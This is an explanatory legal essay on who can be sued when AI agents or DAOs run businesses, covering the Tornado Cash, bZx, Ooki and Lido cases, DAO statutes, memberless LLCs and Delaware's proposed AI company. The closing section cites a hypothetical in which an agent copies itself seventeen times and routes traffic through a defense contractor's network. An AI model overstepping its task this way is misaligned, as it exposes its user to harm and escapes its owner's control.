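The panel held that the pools were not property. Willett reasoned that property must be ownable, and that owners normally have the right to exclude others. Nobody could change or delete the pools, or keep anyone out of them. The pools kept working under the sanctions, so the hackers could still withdraw their money.

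The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count "contracts of any nature" as property. Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a user of an immutable smart contract deals with software that nobody operates. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or withdraw the offer. Willett accepted that a user and an operator could form a contract through a smart contract that the operator still controls.

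Under this reasoning, an immutable escrow can still have legal effect. If the retailer and the developer agree on a sale and use immutable code to handle the money, they have a contract with each other. Willett read state laws on smart contracts in much this way, as covering agreements that two willing parties carry out through software. A customer who deals with an abandoned agent has no willing second party.

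The decision is also fairly narrow. It interprets a word in a sanctions statute and binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The panel did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organization was an "entity" that the government could sanction. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the reasoning would not seem to apply to them. An organization that wants to fix bugs in its code therefore has to keep control that could expose the code to sanctions again.

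The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) notes that the Treasury described the removal as discretionary, which would have left it free to sanction Tornado Cash again. The trial judge then barred it from doing so, as DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* reports.

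Users won their case against the sanctions because the developers had given up control of the pools, but this did not prevent governments from prosecuting the developers. According to DL News, a Dutch court found Alexey Pertsev guilty of money laundering, a verdict he appealed, and US prosecutors charged the co-founder Roman Storm with facilitating money laundering.

### Attaching legal terms to agent payments

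An x402 payment by itself leaves little evidence of the terms behind it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to supply that evidence. The AAA developed the standard with the technology company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google, IBM and Circle.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the buyer's agent retrieves the seller's terms before paying and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact text. The fingerprint becomes part of the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the terms, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its own copy and compare it with the one in the payment record, because changing a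 single word would produce a different code. According to Cejvan (2026), in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, the protocol works alongside x402 and does not require a blockchain.

Appendix E of the Legal Context Protocol sets out how sellers can adopt the protocol in stages. They can start by posting terms at a standard web address and then add the fingerprint. Next, the buyer's key signs the fingerprint, which is much better evidence of consent than the purchase alone. The last stage adds the governing law and a method of resolving disputes.

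The example firm could use the protocol when it buys data. If the provider's terms promised accurate prices and named an arbitrator, the firm would have good evidence for a claim over the ruined $10,000 analysis. It still wouldn't go to arbitration over a one-cent data call. The protocol would add little to the server-room lease, because landlords already put leases in writing and their main concern is whether the tenant can pay.

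The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol helps to prove what the parties agreed to but does not make the agreement enforceable. The association has a commercial interest in the protocol because it could earn fees if agents' contracts sent disputes to its arbitrators.

The legal uncertainty is greatest where sellers only post their terms. The Legal Context Protocol concedes that no binding authority yet settles whether an agent that buys under posted terms has accepted them on behalf of its principal, the person or company it acts for. A signature is stronger evidence of acceptance, but it doesn't settle whether the agent had authority to sign or whether the principal had the legal capacity to make the commitment. If an abandoned agent signed the terms with its own key, the seller could prove exactly what the agent signed but would have nobody to sue.

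## Decentralized autonomous organizations and their legal status when unregistered

Some US states let DAOs register, but a DAO can issue tokens, collect money and let the token holders vote on how to spend it without filing anything. While a customer of an abandoned AI agent may have nobody to sue, a customer of an unregistered DAO may have hundreds of possible defendants, many of whom don't know they could owe anything.

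### From proposal to payment

Suppose the developers of the example firm turn it into a DAO. They issue one million tokens, each carrying one vote, and put the firm's savings of $144,000 into a smart contract that serves as its treasury. A token holder then wants to pay a security company $20,000 to look for weaknesses in the firm's AI agents. Many DAOs on Ethereum follow the sequence below, though the numbers are invented.

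1. A holder with at least 10,000 tokens submits a proposal to the DAO's voting contract. The proposal includes the exact transaction, a transfer of $20,000 in stablecoins from the treasury to the security company's address.
2. A day later, the voting contract records how many tokens each address holds. Only those tokens count, so nobody can vote, pass the tokens to a second address and vote again.
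3. Voting stays open for five days. The proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against, and at least 40,000 votes in favor (4% of the total).
4. The approved transaction waits for two days in another smart contract, known as a timelock. Holders can use the time to check it for tricks, or to sell their tokens if they dislike the result.
5. Anyone can then trigger the payment. No treasurer has to approve it, and none can refuse.

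The firm's AI agents could not wait eight days every time they needed to buy a cent's worth of data. The holders would have to approve a monthly budget and let the agents spend it, so most of the firm's decisions would be made without a vote.

Some DAOs hold their votes off the blockchain to avoid network fees. Token holders vote by signing messages, and a committee then makes the approved payment from a multisignature wallet. The committee can ignore the vote, although everyone would see that it had.

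### How few holders decide

Many token holders never vote, which gives large holders more power than their share of the tokens suggests. If the example firm's holders cast 60,000 votes in total, somebody with 40,000 tokens could pass any proposal alone, including one that sent the whole treasury to their own address. In 2022, one person collected enough tokens to control Build Finance DAO's votes and drained its funds.

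The first large DAO, called The DAO, had fairly dispersed ownership by later standards. In mid-May 2016, its largest investor held less than 4% of the voting tokens, but the top 100, about 1% of its more than 11,000 investors, held just over 46%.

Voting power in Lido started out more concentrated. Lido pools its users' ether, stakes it (puts it up as collateral to help run Ethereum), and keeps part of the rewards. According to the complaint summarized in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Lido's three founders created one billion voting tokens in 2020, put 36% in the treasury, and gave the other 64% to themselves and early investors. In April 2021 the investment firm Paradigm bought 100 million tokens. Andrew Samuels, the investor who brought the lawsuit, bought about 132, so Paradigm's purchase carried roughly 760,000 times as many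 votes as his.

A similar lawsuit alleges that the founders and investors behind Compound, a crypto lending service, together control a significant portion of its votes, according to Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed*. The plaintiffs in these lawsuits have an interest in making control look concentrated. Counts taken from the ledger can also mislead, because an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address and a single investor may spread tokens across many addresses.

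### Decentralized, autonomous, organization

A DAO runs on a decentralized ledger, but control of the DAO is often centralized in ways that the voting figures don't show. Someone may hold keys that let them bypass the vote. The company that first ran bZx, a crypto trading platform, had "administrator keys" that let it update the code, suspend trading and direct users' deposits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). A DAO also usually needs a website, a brand and paid programmers, and a company or foundation often controls those. Lido's founders set up companies to run a website, though the companies' legal documents deny that they control Lido.

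"Autonomous" accurately describes the last step of the example, because the timelock pays without anybody's permission. It describes the earlier steps less accurately, because people write the proposals and vote on them, and Lido allegedly had more than 70 employees, including a chief marketing officer. The word would fit much better if AI agents took over the proposing and voting.

Whether a DAO is an organization is both a legal and a practical question. If it is only software, nobody can sue it, and its token holders are no more responsible for it than users are for a spreadsheet program. If it is a group of people doing business together, legal rules that long predate blockchains already cover such groups.

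### The DAO and the reversal of a theft

The DAO opened for investment on April 30, 2016, as a venture fund with no managers or staff. Christoph Jentzsch of the German blockchain company Slock.it wrote most of its code. Investors sent ether in exchange for tokens and would vote on which contractors' projects to fund. By May 21 the fund had raised more than $150 million. It came to hold about 11.5 million ether, and that May it had nearly 14% of all ether in existence.

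The DAO's design still relied on people and a registered company. Volunteer curators were to check each contractor's identity and each project's legality before investors could vote on the project. The founders also set up DAO.Link, a registered Swiss company, to handle dealings with the conventional legal system.

Several people warned of security flaws in May and June. By June 14 programmers had proposed fixes, but the investors still had to approve them. On June 17 an attacker began taking the money.

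The attack exploited the order in which the program handled withdrawals. When an investor withdrew ether into a separate account, the program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker used a smart contract that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance was updated. An investor with a claim to 100 ether could therefore collect that amount repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, almost a third of the fund, worth around $50 million at the time.

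The DAO's rules then locked the stolen ether for 28 days. Some people argued that the withdrawals were valid because the code allowed them. Others wanted the money back. Meanwhile, volunteer programmers set out to move the remaining funds to safety before anyone could steal those too.

On July 20 most of the Ethereum network switched to new software that moved The DAO's ether to a recovery address, where investors could exchange their tokens for it. This kind of change is called a hard fork. It overrode the effects of the theft but left the record of it in the ledger, although people often describe the fork as rewriting Ethereum's history. The transfer did not require the attacker's key or signature. A minority rejected the change and kept running the old software, and their blockchain continues separately as Ethereum Classic.

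The episode is strong evidence that people can override a DAO. Its investors could not stop the theft by voting, and no administrator could reverse it, but the people who ran the network could overrule the program once enough of them agreed. The episode is weak evidence that anyone would split a blockchain for an ordinary creditor, such as a landlord owed rent by the example firm, because much of the Ethereum community had money in The DAO and the 28-day delay gave them time to act.

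A year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, the legal category that includes shares. The law applied to the fund even though it had no managers, but there was little left to sue because the fund was defunct by then.

### Legal form without a filing

Unlike a corporation, which is created by filing a document, a general partnership requires no document. Under California law, two or more persons form one when they associate to run a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". English law defines a partnership similarly. Two developers who run the example firm together and split the profit are therefore probably partners, even if they have never called themselves that.

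In most US states a partnership can own property and can sue and be sued in its own name, so an unregistered business with partnership status may already have much of what it needs to sign a lease. But its partners are personally liable. California makes general partners "jointly and severally" liable for the partnership's obligations, which means each may have to pay the whole debt.

Suppose three partners run the example firm, which has only $20,000 and owes the retailer $80,000 for the faulty analysis that led to a shop's closure. The retailer could collect the other $60,000 from whichever partner had the money. That partner could then ask the other two for $20,000 each, but would bear the loss if they couldn't pay. If the firm were a corporation, limited liability would normally protect its shareholders from having to pay its debts themselves.

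The broader category of unincorporated association covers groups that people join by consent for a common purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. Courts can treat the association itself as a defendant. Whether its members also owe its debts depends on the state and the kind of association, so this classification poses less risk to a token holder than "partnership" does.

### A stolen key at bZx

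The bZx platform let users lend crypto and trade with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, at first controlled it through a limited liability company, bZeroX LLC. In August 2021 they transferred control to a DAO run by the holders of its BZRX tokens, and dissolved the company. At the time, the platform held $80 million in assets. Kistner had said on a public call that when regulators asked bZx to comply, there would be little it could do, "because we've given it all to the community".

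Three months later, a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to an email. Malicious software in the document gave a thief the developer's private key, and with it access to all the funds that bZx held on two of its three blockchains. Users lost about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims claimed that full repayment would take thousands of years.

Nineteen users who lost $1.7 million between them sued the bZx DAO, its founders and several companies for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California was deciding whether the claims could go ahead, so it had to assume that the users' account was true.

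The defendants argued that bZx was "non-custodial", meaning that users kept control of their own assets. The court considered this irrelevant because one developer's key had given access to everyone's funds. It held that the DAO plausibly owed its users a duty of care, since the platform had promised them safety and thieves had already stolen from it three times in 2020.

To establish a partnership, the users had to show co-ownership of a business for profit. Token holders could propose and vote on hiring, policy and spending, and could vote to pay themselves from the treasury, much as a corporation pays dividends. The defendants replied that these powers covered only a narrow part of the business and that the holders had never agreed to share losses. The court rejected both objections because a partner can have limited powers and, under California law, an agreement to share profits generally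 implies an agreement to share losses.

The defendants' best argument was that, if the users were right, anyone who held a single BZRX token might have unlimited personal liability, which the defendants called a radical expansion of partnership law. The court answered that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability, and it quoted Kistner's remark about regulators. That answer is convincing as applied to Kistner, but less so for somebody who bought fifty dollars' worth of tokens and took no part in the choice.

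The court let the claims proceed against Kistner and two investment companies. It dismissed the claims against Bean and two of the founders' companies, including bZeroX, which had ceased to exist before the theft.

### Serving a lawsuit through a help box

The DAO moved its business to a successor platform and took the name Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued it for running an unregistered trading platform without identity checks. The founders settled related charges for $250,000, according to Blockworks.

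Ooki DAO had no office, officers or registered agent to accept court papers. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains that the CFTC asked the court to let it serve the DAO through the public help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Judge William Orrick agreed, and ruled in December 2022 that the DAO had received proper notice and actually knew about the case.

The DAO never responded to the lawsuit. Two crypto advocacy groups and the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz filed briefs arguing that it was not the kind of thing the CFTC could sue, but they hardly disputed the facts.

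The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Judge Orrick held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under both California and federal law. Its token holders controlled the administrator keys through their votes, and therefore controlled the platform. According to Proskauer, the CFTC had defined the association's members as the holders who voted their tokens, which would exclude people who bought tokens but never voted.

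In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't turn up. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. He also banned it from continuing the violations and ordered it to take down its website.

The order also covered companies that hosted the website or registered its domain name, but it did not require anyone to shut down the program on the blockchain, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Orrick reasoned that removing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect. That is plausible for a service that depends on human customers, because most of them need a web page to use it. AI agents can send transactions directly to a smart contract, so taking down a website would do less to stop a DAO that dealt mainly with them.

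The Ooki DAO case is a weaker precedent than its outcome suggests. The DAO did not defend itself, so Judge Orrick took the CFTC's factual allegations as true, and he didn't have to decide whether any individual token holder owed the penalty.

### Lido and its investors

Samuels bought 132 Lido tokens in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He then sued Lido DAO, claiming that it should have registered the tokens as securities, and sought to represent other buyers. He also sued the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures as partners in the business, which gave him defendants who were in the United States and had money.

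Lido DAO did not answer at first. In June 2024 the court accepted that Samuels had served it through public postings. Under a proposal then posted on Lido's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, token holders would choose a legal entity to respond. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court, saying that it wanted to prevent a default judgment. Although Lido DAO had avoided becoming a company, it evidently found one useful for responding to the lawsuit.

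In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Dolphin's argument that Lido was just a set of programs on Ethereum, which anyone could copy and nobody owned. As Samuels described it, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and hired more than 70 people, and programs don't do those things by themselves. Even if anyone could copy the code, Samuels was suing the people who ran one particular business with it. That business allegedly had more than $30 billion of ether staked and earned about $50 million a year in fees.

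The investment firms denied that Lido was a partnership, though they did not claim that it was just software. Under California's standard rules, a new partner needs the consent of all the others, and a partner who leaves sells their share back to the partnership, whereas Lido's tokens trade freely. Chhabria answered that partners can replace these rules by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had presumably agreed to do so when they designed the tokens. The firms also pointed out that they were companies, but California law allows companies to be partners.

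Samuels argued that only token holders who can meaningfully participate in running the business are partners. Chhabria found it easy to include Paradigm, which had allegedly guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer call. It had voted for Lido to sell it more tokens and said that it looked forward to a more active role. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged that it did much more than buy tokens.

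The dismissal of Robot Ventures shows that critics quoted by DL News overstated this ruling's reach when they complained that even a forum post could make somebody liable. Their worry still has some basis, because Chhabria left open whether the evidence would eventually support a partnership of the founders alone or one that included everybody who had voted or held a token. A small investor cannot tell from the ruling whether they would count as a partner. *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, by the law firm Fenwick, warns that token holders who take an active part in governance may be personally liable.

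Later rulings have kept such cases in court without settling this point. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the district court held that the Lido defendants who sought arbitration had waited too long. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reached the same conclusion in the Compound case that October. Donoho also describes a February 2025 decision by the federal appeals court in New York, which protected people who had merely developed a decentralized exchange from liability as sellers of the tokens traded on it. The Lido case differs because Lido allegedly promoted its own tokens, while the New York case concerned other people's.

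None of the rulings on bZx, Ooki or Lido followed a trial or came from an appeals court. The courts agreed that an unregistered DAO can be a defendant, but they used three tests of membership: holding a token, voting with it, or having a meaningful role in the business.

### When AI agents hold most of the tokens

None of the three cases involved AI agents, so applying the tests to an AI-run organization takes some guesswork. Suppose the example firm is a DAO with one million tokens, and AI agents hold 800,000 of them. A software company deployed the agents that hold 500,000, and an individual developer deployed those that hold the other 300,000. Forty human investors hold 5,000 tokens each. The DAO owes the retailer $80,000 and its treasury is empty.

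AI agents can't be partners because they have no legal personality. A court would probably attribute their tokens and votes to the human or company behind them, as it would their other acts.

| Holder | If holding a token is enough | If voting is necessary | If a meaningful role is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software company (500,000 tokens) | Liable | Liable, if its agents' votes count as its own | Probably liable |
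| The individual developer (300,000) | Liable | Liable, if the agents' votes count as the developer's | Probably liable |
| Forty human investors (5,000 each) | All liable | Those who voted are liable | Probably not liable |

The middle column assumes that the association's members owe its debts, which the Ooki judgment did not decide.

The human investors hold only a fifth of the tokens between them, so they could never outvote the agents. The bZx test would still make them liable for decisions they had no power over, which would be strange. They would also be easy to sue if they had bought their tokens through exchanges that record customers' names. The Lido test gives a more sensible result because it is based on influence.

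The software company could lose everything it owns, but its shareholders' personal assets would normally be safe. The individual developer has no such protection and might have to pay the full $80,000. Anyone who wants to send AI agents into an unregistered DAO therefore has a good reason to do it through a registered company.

The developer's best defense would be lack of involvement. People can become partners without intending to form a partnership, but they do have to associate to run a business together. If the developer told an agent to invest some savings, and it chose the tokens and cast the votes by itself, the developer might never have heard of the DAO. Robot Ventures has so far avoided liability because buying tokens was not enough. The retailer would reply that Robot Ventures was not accused of voting, whereas the developer's agents voted constantly. The retailer's case would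 be even stronger if the developer had known about the DAO and kept taking the profit. There is no clear rule on how much a person must know about an agent's dealings to become a partner through them.

If one developer deployed all the agents and nobody else holds tokens, there is no partnership, because one person cannot form one. The developer would most likely owe all the debts, just as without a DAO, and the token votes would only be part of how the developer's software selects its actions.

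### When no human holds any

Now suppose AI agents with sealed keys hold every token. Their developers have given up control and receive nothing, and no company backs the agents. The DAO still holds votes, earns money and signs up customers.

A partnership needs at least two persons, and an unincorporated association is also a group of persons, but this DAO has no legal persons in it. Chhabria noted that a DAO might be sued under some other theory even if it were not a partnership, but his examples were an association and a claim to enforce a federal right, and neither clearly covers a group with no legal persons. The retailer could send its papers to the DAO's help box, but a court would have no recognized defendant against which to enter a default judgment.

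The retailer would have to look for people whose own conduct made them liable. Anyone who was a partner when the DAO took on the debt would generally still owe it after leaving. If the developers left before the retailer placed its order, the retailer could try to sue them for negligence in releasing the agents. California courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship. The bZx users plausibly had one because they deposited money with a platform that promised to keep it safe. A retailer that bought a bad analysis from an abandoned agent would have a harder time showing such a relationship.

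A court could still order web hosts to stop serving the DAO, as Orrick did, and a stablecoin issuer could freeze the DAO's savings under a lawful order. These measures would hurt the organization but would not compensate the retailer.

Ownership of the treasury is just as unclear. Unlike Tornado Cash's immutable pools, the treasury is under the agents' control, so its stablecoins are probably still property. But the agents cannot own them, the developers have given them up, and neither the partnership cases nor the Tornado Cash decision establishes who would own them.

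Public trading in the tokens could unintentionally give the organization human members again. If two hobbyists each bought a few tokens, they would be the only legal persons in the organization. Under the bZx test, they could be its only partners, personally liable for everything it owed from then on. But under the Lido test, they would have too little influence to be partners, and the retailer would again have nobody to sue.

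## Registered forms for organizations run by software

A retailer owed $80,000 by a DAO of abandoned AI agents may have nobody to sue, because the DAO contains no legal person. Registering the DAO as a company would create a legal person the retailer could sue, even if software made all the decisions. But somebody has to form the company, and company law is usually written for companies with owners.

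A legal wrapper is a registered entity that acts for a DAO or a piece of software. An ordinary company can serve as one. Several US states have also passed laws for businesses governed through blockchain software, as Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

### The DAO statutes

Wyoming's 2021 statute lets a DAO register as a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. As enacted, it requires at least one member, a registered agent in Wyoming, and a public identifier for any smart contract that directly runs the organization. Somebody must also be able to update the smart contracts, which rules out immutable code like Tornado Cash's. Tennessee's 2022 statute follows Wyoming's closely.

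Utah's statute, in force since 2024, regulates the software more closely. The code must be open source and have undergone quality testing, and outsiders must have a way to contact the DAO. In the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that registers many foreign companies, a 2022 statute requires anyone with at least 25% of a DAO's voting rights to prove their identity.

In the example DAO, a software company's AI agents hold 50% of the tokens, an individual developer's agents hold 30%, and forty human investors hold the rest. If they had registered the DAO in Wyoming or Tennessee, the retailer could collect from the DAO's treasury but normally not from any of them. If they had registered it in the Marshall Islands, the software company and the developer would probably have to identify themselves, while the investors, with 0.5% each, would not.

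Wyoming added a second form in 2024, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It can exist without filing anything, although it can file the name of an agent who accepts court papers. It protects its members from its debts, but it must have at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. The example DAO has only 42 legal persons behind it, and its AI agents could not count toward the 100 because a member has to be a person. The investors would also dislike the rule against paying them dividends.

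These statutes are useful to people who want to share an organization with AI agents. They are of little use to a DAO whose tokens all belong to abandoned agents, since even Wyoming's LLC needs at least one member. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, reports that adoption of Wyoming's form has been slow and attributes this to practical questions such as who signs the bank's paperwork and who is responsible when somebody sues.

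### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks US law already allows a company without any human in it. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), Bayern describes a way to create one.

1. A developer forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The developer adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever a particular piece of software decides, within stated limits.
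3. The developer withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.
4. The LLC continues to exist, and its operating agreement still binds it to follow the software.

The software controls a legal person without becoming one. If the method worked, the example firm's LLC would own the $144,000 in savings and hold the lease on the server room, and the retailer could sue a defendant with assets. Nobody would be entitled to the profits, so the LLC could keep them indefinitely.

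The third step is the doubtful one, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has lost all its members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that many states have adopted, gives the company 90 days to find a new member. Bayern argues that the developer could use the operating agreement to override the 90-day rule before leaving, because the rule is not on the model act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change.

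Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogs* (2018), after reviewing New York's statute, the model act and the case law on legal personality. Scherer's position seems stronger. The 90 days make most sense as time for a company to replace a member who has died or left, and it would be strange if a members' agreement could keep a company going forever with no members.

Bayern's second method avoids the rule about memberless companies. The developer forms two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both, so each LLC still has one member. Corporate statutes often restrict circular ownership, for example by limiting the votes attached to the shares, but LLC statutes are generally looser. A judge might still refuse to treat the loop as a genuine company, and no court appears to have ruled on either method.

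A developer may not need Bayern's methods. Scherer accepts that an AI system could effectively control an LLC, and the simplest way is for a human member to stay on and never interfere. A bank could then identify the company's owner, whereas under either of Bayern's methods it would get no satisfactory answer if it asked which humans owned or controlled the company.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's argument seriously and found it alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2017) predicts that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. A company would also give an algorithm an identity it could use to trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was an algorithm.

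LoPucki doubts that a government could ban such companies effectively. American registrars generally don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones to close. States and countries also compete for registration fees, and a company banned in one place could move to another.

The point about registrars has held up well, especially now that US companies no longer have to report their owners to the Treasury. The prediction about crime is more speculative. A criminal AI agent can already hold crypto without a company, and forming a company would give the police a registered agent to question and perhaps a bank account to freeze. A company would help most with crimes that depend on looking respectable, such as invoice fraud.

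### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering a legal form made for AI agents. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Spotlight Delaware reports that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's plans for an AI sandbox, a supervised trial in which regulators can relax some rules.

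In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), John Nay and Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez make the case for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Both back the plan, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project's work with industry. They argue that a ban would fail and that a legal form would give people harmed by an AI agent a definite target for their claims. Without such a form, they expect the business to move offshore and onto "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court".

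They also cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, which Nay co-wrote, arguing that several states' laws do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. According to GovTech, Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. Both statements could be true, because a human could form the company and then leave the agent to run it.

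#### Terms of the draft

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would let only entities organized in Delaware apply to join the sandbox. An applicant would have to describe the planned test and its risks, explain how it would wind the business down, and list any state rules from which it wanted an exemption. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide on applications, but it could not waive criminal or consumer-protection law.

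A successful applicant would form an AIC and become its only member. An AI agent would be the manager, with authority to run the business and make contracts for it. The AIC would own its property, could sue and be sued, and could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The test could last at most 24 months.

That limit would be a problem for the example firm's landlord, who wants a three-year lease. The draft gives the landlord some protection by requiring the member to perform any continuing duties after the test or find someone else to do so. A less obvious obstacle is that an AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, excluding individuals. Read literally, this means the firm could sell analysis to the retailer's company but not to a sole trader, and its dealings with freelance contractors would be in doubt.

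The June draft also gives the agent less power than its backers suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. If a customer refused to pay, the agent would have to persuade the member to go to court.

#### The member's money

The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or cash equivalents. The definitions of cash and cash equivalents cover money, bank deposits and short-term marketable securities. Stablecoins probably don't qualify, so a firm that kept all $144,000 of its savings in them would likely break the rule despite being solvent. Cuban's company with an agent and a stablecoin would apparently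 also need a bank account.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the AIC has $60,000 in cash and owes the retailer $80,000. If the AIC were an ordinary corporation with no other assets, the retailer would get $60,000 and lose the other $20,000. But an AIC would need more than $130,000 in assets to be adequately capitalized, so its member would have to add just over $70,000. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft lets creditors enforce that duty, so the retailer could recover the whole debt if the member had the money.

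On its face, the duty to add capital gives an AIC's creditors more than they would get from an ordinary company, which complicates the main criticism of the plan. The law professor Andrew Baker told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield seemed excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The draft says that a member does not owe an AIC's debts merely because it is the member. It makes exceptions if the member used the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or let it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

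Baker's worry is stronger if the member is a shell. The member must prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft contains no comparable duty to keep the member itself funded. If the member had only $10,000 left when the retailer made its claim, the retailer would be $10,000 short, and the humans who owned the member would normally not have to pay the difference.

#### Knowledge, records and shutdown

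The draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The presumption of knowledge directly addresses a problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, where Singapore's judges had to ask what a programmer had known about a program's trades. A customer who accused the example firm of knowingly selling a faulty analysis would not have to find a human who knew about the fault. But the facts that a model trained on much of the internet "can derive" could be nearly unlimited, so courts would have to find a sensible boundary.

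The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the member must keep the business records for at least two years after the test. The applicant must also swear that it can terminate the agent. If the AIC is left without an agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint another within 30 days.

Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must tell them the member's name and contact details, the date the test should end, and where to complain. It must also tell them that Delaware does not endorse the service. Officials could suspend the test and order the AIC to dissolve if they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

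Bayern's methods would be harder to use with an AIC, which dissolves if it has no member and cannot be a member of another AIC. The wording does not obviously prevent an AIC and an ordinary LLC from owning each other, but the committee could refuse an applicant with such a structure, and officials could act if one appeared later.

#### Critics and legislative status

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26, 2026, asking for documents on the plan's safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that Comer fears owners could escape responsibility for harm, and that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs.

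Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, sees a conflict of interest in the fact that the public case for the plan comes from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". These interests are a good reason for an outside review of the results, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

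The drafters have not settled how much risk they would accept. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could but said he did not believe a company would do that. The committee could reject such an application, so the safeguard depends more on the committee's judgment than on the draft's wording.

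As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's General Assembly, according to Quinn. A state representative on the sandbox subcommittee does not expect lawmakers to consider it before 2027. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a $1,000 annual tax on AICs. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it.

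### The A-corp and the problem of counting AIs

A court must establish which AI agent acted before it can hold the agent's owner responsible. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein, and Salib (Institute for Law & AI), gives the example of a person who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

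The paper distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to the human or company it acts for. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting entity with reasonably coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. The paper argues that thin identification is not enough, because agents will increasingly do things that their owners neither ordered nor could have prevented.

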